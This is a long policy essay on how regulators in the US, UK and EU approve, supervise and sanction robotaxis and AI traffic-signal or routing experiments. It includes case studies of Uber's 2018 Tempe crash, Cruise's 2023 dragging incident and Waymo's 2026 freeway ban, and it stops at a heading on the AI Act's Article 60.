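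A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify because some standards assume a human driver. Its maker can apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to a notice from NHTSA (2025), the agency publishes the application, minus anything the company has asked to keep confidential, and requests more information until it can judge the merits. It then invites public comments and announces a decision.

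Zoox went through this process in 2026. Comments on its application closed on 10 April, and the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The NHTSA (2026) record lists supporting documents including an owner's manual, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders.

NHTSA excused Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Its legal ground was that full compliance would have prevented Zoox from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. This judgment is mainly about the vehicle's equipment. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the car would drive properly.

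NHTSA therefore added conditions. *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) says that Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its cars run. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures, and it can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The agency therefore has more control over Zoox's fleet, which numbered 105 cars in July, than over Waymo's thousands of robotaxis, which don't need the exemption because they have steering wheels.

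NHTSA has begun work on standards for how automated vehicles drive. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. Morrison expects the first standards before the end of the Trump administration.

### Zoox and Tesla

Tesla told NHTSA that its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard, instead of seeking an exemption. It began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day and announced it the next. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which covers an estimated 1,000 cars, the agency asks how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit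 With NHTSA Safety Probe*, reports that Tesla considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls.

Zoox had earlier done much the same as Tesla, although the contrast makes it look like the more careful company. It certified its own robotaxi in 2022, and NHTSA investigated. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had followed "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors were compulsory. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA granted a narrower exemption for demonstrations. According to Just Auto, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all federal standards. The demonstration was openly a trial, since NHTSA said one of its purposes was to "learn from early rider experience".

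Tesla's argument may also soon matter less. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) points out that every car maker normally self-certifies, and that NHTSA already proposes to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive. The existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes rewriting them. But pedestrians have more reason to worry about whether the software will detect them than about a missing pedal, and neither company had to pass a federal driving test.

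The exemption adds continuing supervision. Zoox has to report a car that stops in the wrong place even if nothing hits it, and NHTSA can adjust the exemption's conditions in response. The Cybercab has no such conditions, and the opening of the inquiry did not stop Tesla from running it or planning to expand the service. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but the state relies largely on the company's own statements about its vehicles.

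By late November, Zoox was charging for rides in Las Vegas. In San Francisco, where it also needs state permission to charge, it added eight neighbourhoods in December but still offered only free rides, to members of its early-rider programme. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) describes these rides as given in exchange for feedback. The passengers have at least joined a waiting list for the trial.

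### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicle for public use outside a test. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, and can charge for driverless rides only once it has the commission's deployment permit.

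To test with a driver, a company must show the DMV evidence of $5 million in insurance or other funds to pay for injuries, and of a programme for training its drivers. To test without a driver, it must describe the roads and conditions the vehicle can handle, show that it has a communication link to the vehicle, notify local authorities and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicle. To deploy the vehicle, it must also summarise its test results, fit a data recorder and certify that the vehicle meets federal standards or has an exemption.

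The DMV examines this evidence but does not test the car's driving itself. Its 2025 draft rules set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. That would expose crude faults, but by the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a serious-injury crash could not exclude a rate of such crashes hundreds of times higher than that of human drivers.

The stages limit how many people an unsafe system can endanger, and they give the state a permit it can revoke. One unavoidable weakness is that the safety driver's skill hides the software's mistakes. A company can complete the first stage without a crash because its drivers intervened in time, so the DMV needs to know how often they intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

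### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Companies in Britain can already test automated vehicles on public roads without a special permit if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a person, in the car or outside it, is ready to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for vehicles that drive themselves without such a person. The government plans to bring the Act's full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would allow small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026, under the Act's permit scheme for automated passenger services.

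A pilot permit involves more local consent than anything in federal US law. For a taxi-like service, the national authority needs the agreement of the area's taxi licensing body, which in London is Transport for London. It must also consult the road authorities and emergency services that the pilot is likely to affect, and consider how well the service would meet the needs of disabled passengers. The permit holder must publish reports on how the service meets those needs.

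Under the full system, a vehicle will need authorisation, and a named company will be answerable for how it drives. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep at the wheel. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to meet the standard, so its effect will depend on how the authorities apply it.

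| Permission | What the authority sees first | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | Usually no more than the company's statement | Whether the software drives safely |
| US exemption | Evidence that the vehicle is as safe overall without the missing equipment | How well each new software version drives |
| California, with a driver | Insurance and driver training | Whether the drivers stay alert |
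| California, without a driver | Operating conditions, remote link, plan for emergency services | How the car handles rare situations |
| California, deployment | Test results and federal compliance | Whether those results hold on new roads and versions |
| British pilot | Safety evidence, with local consent and consultation | Whether a small pilot reveals rare failures |

The European Union has its own rules for real-world tests of AI in vehicles, in Article 60a of the AI Act.

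### When the software changes

A robotaxi company may release new software many times during one permit. US federal law lets it install an update without approval, even on every car at once, provided the cars still meet the equipment standards. If the update fixes a safety defect, the law treats it as a recall and the company has to report it. Zoox recalled its entire fleet in July 2026 after one of its cars drove into heavy smoke at a fire, and the remedy was a software update.

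This arrangement gives NHTSA a record of the faults companies have fixed, but not of the new behaviour they have introduced. An update meant to make cars merge more assertively needs no report if the company sees no defect. California has more control when an update would let cars drive in new areas, on new types of road or at higher speeds, because the company needs the DMV's approval first. A new version that drives differently on the same roads may not need approval.

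UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. The United States does not. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates, with a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must:

1. identify which vehicles will receive it and check that it is compatible with them;
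2. assess whether it affects any system that the authorities have approved;
3. get the approval extended, where necessary, before releasing it;
4. tell users about an update sent over the air, and make sure the car returns to the old version or a safe state if installation fails;
5. keep records that show which software each vehicle has.

The regulation makes it much easier to establish which software version a vehicle was running when it crashed. But the manufacturer is the first to assess whether an update matters, and the regulation has no equivalent of the pass marks in the FDA's change plans. A city or state that can set its own conditions could ask for each major version to run first with safety drivers, then in a small part of the fleet.

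### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber had first tried to test in San Francisco without a permit. California cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars in December 2016, and the company sent them to Arizona, which had welcomed automated vehicles and required very little of companies testing them. Fifteen months later, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at night.

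The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 350 feet away and could easily have stopped. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her previous movement. It never predicted that she would walk into the car's path, partly because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

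The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act, but the driver was watching a phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was in control. In Volvo's later simulations, those systems avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

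The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as other contributing factors.

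Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although the company had made one safety driver's attention the only safeguard. The driver, whose attention failed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A competent reviewer could have found several of these weaknesses in advance by asking what would happen if the driver looked away. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing and then evaluate it. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had made these assessments voluntary, and the agency began its first update of that guidance in July 2026. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 but has since returned to the business with Lucid and Nuro. By November 2026, the three companies were testing cars near San Francisco with no driver.

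### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had passed through all of California's stages. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

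Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that nobody told the officials what they had missed. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then.

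On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Misleading the commission about the crash |
| NHTSA, 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors, 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report in a federal investigation |

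The fines add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so they would hardly have affected its decisions. Losing the permits did far more damage, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case is good evidence that suspending a permit is a powerful sanction. It also shows how much the DMV relied on Cruise for evidence. The department could have demanded the car's complete recording, instead of a presentation, before meeting anyone from the company. Britain's Act addresses the same danger by making it a crime for a company responsible for an authorised vehicle to withhold or falsify safety information, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is badly injured.

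### Crash reports

Cruise submitted its reports to NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company has to report certain crashes on public roads if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control at the last moment.

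NHTSA relaxed the order from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the more serious crashes. These include any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, triggers an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

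A five-day deadline gives companies more time to gather facts, and few investigations depend on getting a report sooner. Dropping the tow-away crashes is a bigger loss for research, because minor crashes are common enough to reveal a pattern before anyone dies. The public version also omits details, because companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether an update made a fleet more dangerous.

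In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Whether accidental or deliberate, the delay would make Tesla's crash record look better than it was until the reports arrived. NHTSA can detect missing reports by comparing company reports with police records, insurance claims and complaints from drivers.

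The order also misses dangerous events that don't involve a collision. In July 2026, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. If a robotaxi blocks the road and an ambulance arrives two minutes late, a patient may die without anyone filing a crash report. Zoox's duty to report inappropriate stops covers part of this gap, but it applies to only one company. California law has instead, since July 2026, let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

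### Waymo on California's freeways

After events of this kind, California's DMV found on 11 November 2026 that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that another tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and there had been no collision.

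The California DMV has barred Waymo from both testing and deploying its robotaxis on the state's freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company cannot continue the drives as tests. Waymo also paused freeway rides nationwide but continued city service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

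Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had, which seems hard to reconcile with an imminent hazard. But that figure covers city streets, and the ban applies to freeways. Even on city streets, an average over 271 million miles could hide a rare failure at a particular kind of site. Construction workers behind a line of cones depend on drivers to stay out, and a car that enters at freeway speed could kill several of them.

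The DMV also had reason to doubt Waymo's repairs. The company had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones or ramp closures. It had suspended freeway rides, resumed them, and then had the same kind of failure again. A regulator can learn from a recall notice that the company has installed new software, but not whether the software works.

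KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. The DMV could reasonably ask Waymo to test its vehicles at staged closures with different signs, lighting and layouts, and then on freeways with safety drivers. By the rule of three, even 300 varied closures without a mistake would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, which may be too high for a fleet that passes closures every night.

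This intervention was more precise than the one against Cruise. The state barred Waymo from the roads where the failure had occurred but let it keep running the service for which there was good evidence. The state acted within a week of the incidents on Route 101, before anyone was hurt.

### Slow approval and the people outside the car

Supporters of faster approval argue that every delay means more people are killed by human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for RAND, Kalra and Groves simulated many possible futures. In nearly all of them, allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The gain came from replacing some human driving earlier and from the cars improving with experience.

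Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer for every 5 million miles. The service now drives 17 million miles a month, so suspending all of it would lead to roughly three or four more serious crashes each month if people drove the same distance themselves. A regulator should count the victims of those crashes too, even though they can't be identified.

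However, the argument assumes that the car is already safer than the driver it replaces. If it is, pedestrians benefit immediately, and their interests largely stop conflicting with those of future road users. Uber's car in 2018 was far from meeting that standard. Herzberg was exposed to additional danger so that later cars could be safer, and medicine has ethics boards for this kind of situation. Waymo's record cannot establish that Tesla's or Zoox's cars are safer than human drivers, because they use different software, or that Waymo's own cars would be safer on a new kind of road.

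Kalra and Groves also knew how safe their simulated cars were, whereas a regulator may need billions of miles of driving to confirm a 10% improvement in the death rate. Insisting on proof before deployment could therefore keep a good system off the road for years. Staged permits are a sensible compromise, provided that each stage is small enough for its failures to be tolerable and the authority can expand or restrict permits quickly. A company with strong evidence should not have to wait months for permission to add another neighbourhood.

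Bystanders have few ways to influence whether automated vehicles are tested on their roads, and they can't refuse to take part. Zoox needed an exemption because its car lacked human controls, and the public could comment on it. Waymo's Jaguar needed no exemption, so there was no such consultation. California cities don't issue the permits. Hall describes how Santa Monica residents complained about beeping, glare and queues at Waymo's charging lots, and the council declared the lots' overnight operation a public nuisance. The city could go to court over noise from the parked cars, but the state decided whether the cars were safe to drive past the city's schools. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near one of those schools, causing minor injuries.

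A state could add a few independent people to its permit reviews, including an engineer and someone who represents pedestrians and road workers. They would see the confidential safety evidence and publish their reasons. They should review the first drive without a safety driver, each new type of road and any return to service after a suspension, because the risk to bystanders changes most at those points. Having an ethics board review every software release would be unworkable, and most board members know little about braking distances.

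## Experiments on traffic signals, routing and dispatch

Cities run many of their own traffic signals, so they can decide whether software may experiment with the timing, whereas California's cities don't license the robotaxis on their streets. Cities have much less say over navigation apps and ride-hailing dispatch, the software that matches cars with passengers. Experiments on signals, navigation and dispatch resemble website tests more closely than experiments on robotaxis do, because the software makes the same small decision thousands of times a day and much of the result is visible within minutes.

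### Signals that adjust themselves

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed the Surtrac signal system at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. It adapts to traffic without trial and error. A computer at each junction models the approaching vehicles that cameras have detected, calculates the sequence of green lights that minimises their total delay, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. It can revise the plan every second, while the ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum signal times.

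Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) report in *SURTRAC* that, on average, travel times fell by 26%, waiting by 41% and estimated emissions by 21%. They drove 12 routes through the area in March, before the change, and again in June, with three or four runs for each period of the day. In three of the four periods, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least one measure, though in the evening rush two of those four got worse only in the number of stops. The researchers did not report how long pedestrians waited, and they listed better service for pedestrians among future improvements.

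Google's Green Light infers how a junction's signals work from driving patterns in Google Maps and suggests new timings, which city engineers can adopt or ignore. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that engineers have used Green Light's suggestions at 114 junctions. INRIX, a traffic-data company working with the city, found 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops on average at newly retimed junctions. This is better evidence than Google's own estimates, which rely on early before-and-after data (*Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*). But the programme picks congestion hotspots, and a junction chosen in a bad month may improve somewhat without new timings.

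Other cities let AI choose the timing directly. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a set of permitted plans. Time spent at the one junction it controls fell by about 30%. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports a 12.9% rise in average speeds with a model covering 360 junctions. Neither figure measures safety, and faster traffic can make a crossing more dangerous.

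### Reinforcement learning on real streets

Reinforcement learning systems usually need a lot of trial and error, which could jam a city's traffic, so researchers tend to train them in simulators. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11–32% less delay with reinforcement learning than with well-tuned conventional signals, but only in simulation, and notes that many studies simplify how real signals work.

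*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang et al., 2026) describes a language model that was trained in a simulator and now manages signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day in a Chinese city. Experts at the traffic authority approve its routine plans before they take effect, but after an accident it can change the signals immediately, under supervision.

FuzzyLight comes closest to learning from live traffic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for three months at 22 junctions in two Chinese cities. A fixed rule gives the next green to the movement with the most waiting vehicles, and a neural network decides how long the green lasts. To explore, the software adds a small random variation to that time, then keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. *FuzzyLight* reports that the neural network still needs some interaction with real traffic, which implies that it kept learning during the test.

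The researchers report an efficiency gain of up to 48% over the timings engineers had set. Stops fell by 46% and 38% in the two cities at rush hour and by about half in both at the quietest times, but by only 11% and 4% in ordinary daytime hours. The shortest green is supposed to equal the time a pedestrian needs to cross, yet the published settings list a minimum of one second. That value may apply only to the simulations, since the researchers also mention separate safety modules for pedestrians on the street. A road authority should check the value in the controller itself.

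| System | Who acts on its decisions | Does it learn by trial on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Surtrac | The signals follow them directly | No, it plans from a traffic model |
| Green Light | City engineers decide | No, it recommends timings |
| San Anselmo controller | The signals follow them directly | No, it simulates permitted plans |
| Traffic-R1 | Experts approve routine plans | No, it trained in a simulator |
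| I-24 speed limits, Tennessee | Signs follow them, within fixed rules | No, it trained in a simulator |
| FuzzyLight | The signals follow them, within time limits | Apparently yes |

Probably only FuzzyLight counts as automated experimentation under the strict definition. The others may still be experiments on the public in the ordinary sense, because nobody knew beforehand how well they would work.

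### What happened to crashes on Interstate 24

Most evaluations of these deployments measure only delays, stops or queues, but researchers studying Tennessee's variable speed limits also counted crashes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The learned policy lowers the posted limits before drivers reach slow traffic. The team first ran it in shadow mode, without control of the signs, and gave it control on 8 March 2024.

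Fixed rules can override the policy, for example when it would post a speed too far from that of the traffic. Excluding signs with lower legal maximums, the system used the policy's choice about 98% of the time, but in the eastbound rush hour the rules overrode about one decision in seven. An average over the whole day would not have shown how much the system relied on the rules when the road was busiest.

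The researchers report that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%, but the counts support a much weaker claim:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the signs were, or would have been, showing reduced limits | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The 26% appears to come from adding the 14% fall in the top row to the 12% rise below it. This calculation uses the other crashes as a guide to what would have happened without the system, which is debatable. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. An older, rule-based program also ran the signs for more than eight months of the "after" year, so the figures are weak evidence of the learned policy's effect.

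Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier incident, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. This is more promising, since an early warning should prevent such crashes. But the same road project includes overhead signs that close lanes after a crash, which could account for part of the drop.

### Why comparing drivers gives the wrong answer

A navigation company might test a new version of its app by giving it to a random half of drivers. This test suffers from interference, meaning that the version one driver gets affects other drivers' results. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour cross a town. The main road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour on it. A shortcut through residential streets takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 40 cars an hour. The old version sends everyone along the main road, and the new one sends everyone through the shortcut.

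| Who has the new version | Journey with the old version | Journey with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 minutes | – |
| A random half | 25 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Everyone | – | 35 minutes |

In the A/B test, the new version saves 2.5 minutes. When the company gives it to everyone, the journey takes five minutes longer than before. The test misses this because it measures the shortcut when it is half empty. The random assignment is sound, and including more drivers would not correct the error.

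Interference affects dispatch in the same way. Suppose 100 people request rides and only 80 cars are free. If half of them have a new version that lets them claim cars first, all 50 of those passengers get a ride, but only 30 of the other 50 do. In the test, the new version appears to raise the share of passengers who get a ride from 60% to 100%. Once everyone has it, the share is 80%, the same as without it, because there are still only 80 cars.

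A learner that assigns drivers one by one can make a related mistake even with accurate data. If it counts only each driver's own travel time, it will keep using the shortcut until both routes take equally long, which in this example happens at about 570 cars an hour. The drivers' average journey would be shortest at about 430, so the learner sends about 140 too many cars an hour through the residential streets, even without considering the people who live there.

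### Switchback tests

A switchback test avoids most of this problem by switching the whole city between versions. The operator divides the test period into blocks of time, randomly assigns a version to each block and compares the results. In the routing example, journeys would take 30 minutes in some blocks and 35 in others, which is the comparison the company needs. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use the method because their customers compete for the same drivers.

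The blocks have to be long enough for the effects of the previous version to wear off. If the shortcut is still jammed when the old version returns at nine o'clock, analysts will wrongly attribute the first few minutes of delay to the old version. With one-hour blocks and jams that take 15 minutes to clear, they might discard the first quarter of every hour. With longer blocks, they discard a smaller share of the data but have fewer blocks to compare, and the number of blocks affects the precision of the result more than the number of drivers does.

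In a test reported in an earlier version of *Traffic-R1* (2025), the model and human operators controlled ten junctions in alternate weeks for six weeks. Average queues in the evening rush were 9.3% shorter with the model. (The 2026 version claims a reduction of more than 5%.) Tens of thousands of drivers passed through each day, but the test had only six blocks, one for each week. Three weeks can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so even if the two methods were equally good and the order was random, the model would have had a 5% chance of getting the three weeks with the shortest queues.

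A switchback test gives a better estimate because it exposes everyone to the new version. If that version is dangerous, the whole city has it for about half the test, and nobody can opt out, since a driver who deletes the app still sits in the traffic it creates. An A/B test protects the comparison group less than it seems to. In the example, other people's detours shortened the journeys of drivers who kept the old version from 30 to 25 minutes. The detours could equally have delayed them, so an operator should not tell an ethics board that the comparison group is unaffected.

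Before a test, the operator should judge the new version as if everyone will get it. The operator can limit exposure by testing in one district at first, as long as few journeys cross its boundary, or by testing only at hours when ambulances and school traffic are least likely to be caught in a jam.

### Who bears the cost of a detour

In the routing example, the test sends 500 cars an hour down the residential streets, or about one every seven seconds. The drivers' journey times won't measure the harm to residents.

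In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at busy times because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. A judge overturned the ban that August. The town had a real grievance, but closing the streets also moves the traffic onto other people's roads, so we can't tell from complaints alone whether rerouting does more harm than good.

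The effect of rerouting on crashes is difficult to measure because crashes on any one street are rare. Suppose a residential street has one injury crash every four years and rerouting doubles the rate. Over a six-week test on 100 such streets, the expected number of crashes would rise from about three to six. Even without rerouting, there would be six or more about 7% of the time. A company that finds no clear increase after such a test has learned very little. Vehicle speeds, traffic counts and sudden braking on each street would give an earlier warning, though none directly measures injuries.

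Experiments can harm drivers too. Rosenblat and Hwang, researchers at the institute Data & Society, ask whether services such as Google Maps, Waze and Uber violate expectations that the companies have created. A driver who asks for the fastest route will probably assume the app has picked the route it estimates to be fastest. If the app is exploring, it may instead suggest a road because it has too little data about it. A few minutes' delay is a small harm to someone going shopping, but not to someone driving a relative to hospital. A similar experiment in dispatch can send a driver on a longer unpaid trip to collect a passenger.

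An app could disclose exploratory routes, let drivers refuse them, and avoid assigning them when the destination is a hospital. Excluding those trips would make the data less representative, but the company would still learn about the road from other drivers.

### The federal procedure for experimental devices

The United States has a formal procedure for experiments on the road, set out in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. A highway agency that wants to try a device the manual doesn't allow, or to use a device in a way it doesn't allow, must first ask the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which publishes the manual. Only the public agency or toll operator responsible for the road can apply, so a technology company has to partner with one.

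In its request, the agency must explain the problem, how the device departs from the manual and why it expects the device to work better. It must give the location and dates, and any evidence from earlier use. It must also include a detailed evaluation plan with before-and-after measurements and close monitoring, especially in the early stages.

The agency must agree to end the experiment whenever it finds significant safety concerns that the experiment may have caused. FHWA can also withdraw its approval. The agency must restore the site so that it complies with the manual within three months of the end date, although a device can stay while FHWA considers a formal request to add it to the manual. The agency sends progress reports every six months and a final report within three months of finishing.

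In most cases this procedure does not apply to signal-timing software. The manual governs what road users see and sets some limits on timing, but it leaves the length of each green largely to engineers. If a learning algorithm changes a green from 30 seconds to 38 within those limits, the signal still complies, so the city does not need permission to depart from the manual. The procedure would apply if the algorithm varied the length of the yellow light from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan, which the manual forbids, or if a developer wanted to add a new signal for automated cars.

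The manual allows a drop of no more than 10 miles per hour between successive signs that warn of slowing traffic. In the Interstate 24 system, Zhang and colleagues' software removes any speed that would break this rule before the policy chooses one.

A city may need federal permission to test an unfamiliar sign at one junction, but not to let an algorithm experiment with green times at a hundred. The distinction makes some sense, because drivers already know what a green light means but can be confused by an unfamiliar sign. But the algorithm can also cause harm with familiar lights, for example by making pedestrians wait so long that they cross on red.

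A city could adopt FHWA's conditions voluntarily for signal software. Restoring the site would take little work if engineers planned for it. The Surtrac team stored its settings separately in the signal controller so that each junction could easily return to its original state. Drivers who changed routes because of the new timings may take longer to return to their old ones.

### Private experiments and city contracts

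No US agency routinely reviews a navigation or dispatch experiment before a private company runs it. The Common Rule rarely applies to such companies, and FHWA's procedure covers traffic control devices, not routes suggested by a phone app. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but usually after people have been affected. The European Union's AI Act may add duties for systems that manage road traffic.

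Licensing gives some cities more influence over ride-hailing. New York City requires the large companies to hand over trip records and pay drivers a minimum amount for each trip. These rules limit how much money a driver can lose in a dispatch test and give the city data to check this, though they were not written for experiments.

A city that uses a company's signal software can set conditions by contract. Vancouver joined Google's Green Light program in July 2026, and Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) describes the terms. Google's recommendations are advisory, and its technology does not connect to the city's signals. Vancouver pays nothing, held no competitive bidding and can leave on 60 days' notice. That notice period is harmless here because the city can ignore a bad recommendation the same day, but it would be far too long for a system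 that controlled the signals directly.

For direct control, a road authority should require a switch that its own staff can use at any time to restore the previous timing plan. The contract should also cover:

- the shortest crossing time and longest pedestrian wait, set by the authority and locked against changes by the learner;
- notice of when exploration is on, at which junctions, and by how much green times may vary;
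- results for each route and for people on foot, as well as the average for drivers;
- access to the raw logs, so that someone other than the supplier can repeat the analysis.

A city has less bargaining power over a navigation company that isn't its supplier. It can offer live information about closures and roadworks, which the company needs for accurate routes, in exchange for traffic counts and advance notice of tests. It could also ask the company to keep exploratory routes away from schools at opening and closing times. If the company refuses, the city can still narrow a street, lower its speed limit or restrict turns, which would protect residents whichever navigation app drivers use.

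## The European rules on testing in real-world conditions

A US city can usually let a learning algorithm vary how long its traffic lights stay green without approval from outside the road authority. In the European Union, the same test may need a public authority's approval under the AI Act, a product-safety law from 2024. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026, extending its testing rules to medical devices and creating a separate route for cars, aircraft and trains. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the new provisions start to apply.

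### Which systems the rules cover

The rules cover tests outside a laboratory or simulation, before a system goes on sale or into service. They apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which will eventually have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

| System | Where the Act lists it | Testing rule | High-risk duties begin |
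|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic management | Annex III | Article 60 | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | Annex III | Article 60 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, such as insulin-dosing software | Annex I, Section A | Article 60 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and trains | Annex I, Section B | Article 60a | When vehicle, aviation and rail law adopts them |

A hospital that builds triage software for its own wards counts as a developer, so it needs approval for a test just as a company would.

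Traffic software is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus excludes from that category systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A developer could argue that its signal software only reduces delay. That argument is fairly good if a separate conflict monitor and locked crossing times would keep people safe whatever the software did, but weak if the software can shorten the crossing times itself. A navigation app that tries out routes probably doesn't count as managing road traffic, so the rules would not protect residents of a quiet street it sends drivers down.

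The AI Act still exempts research and testing before a system is marketed, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. Developers therefore cannot avoid the rules by describing a live test as research.

### Article 60, step by step

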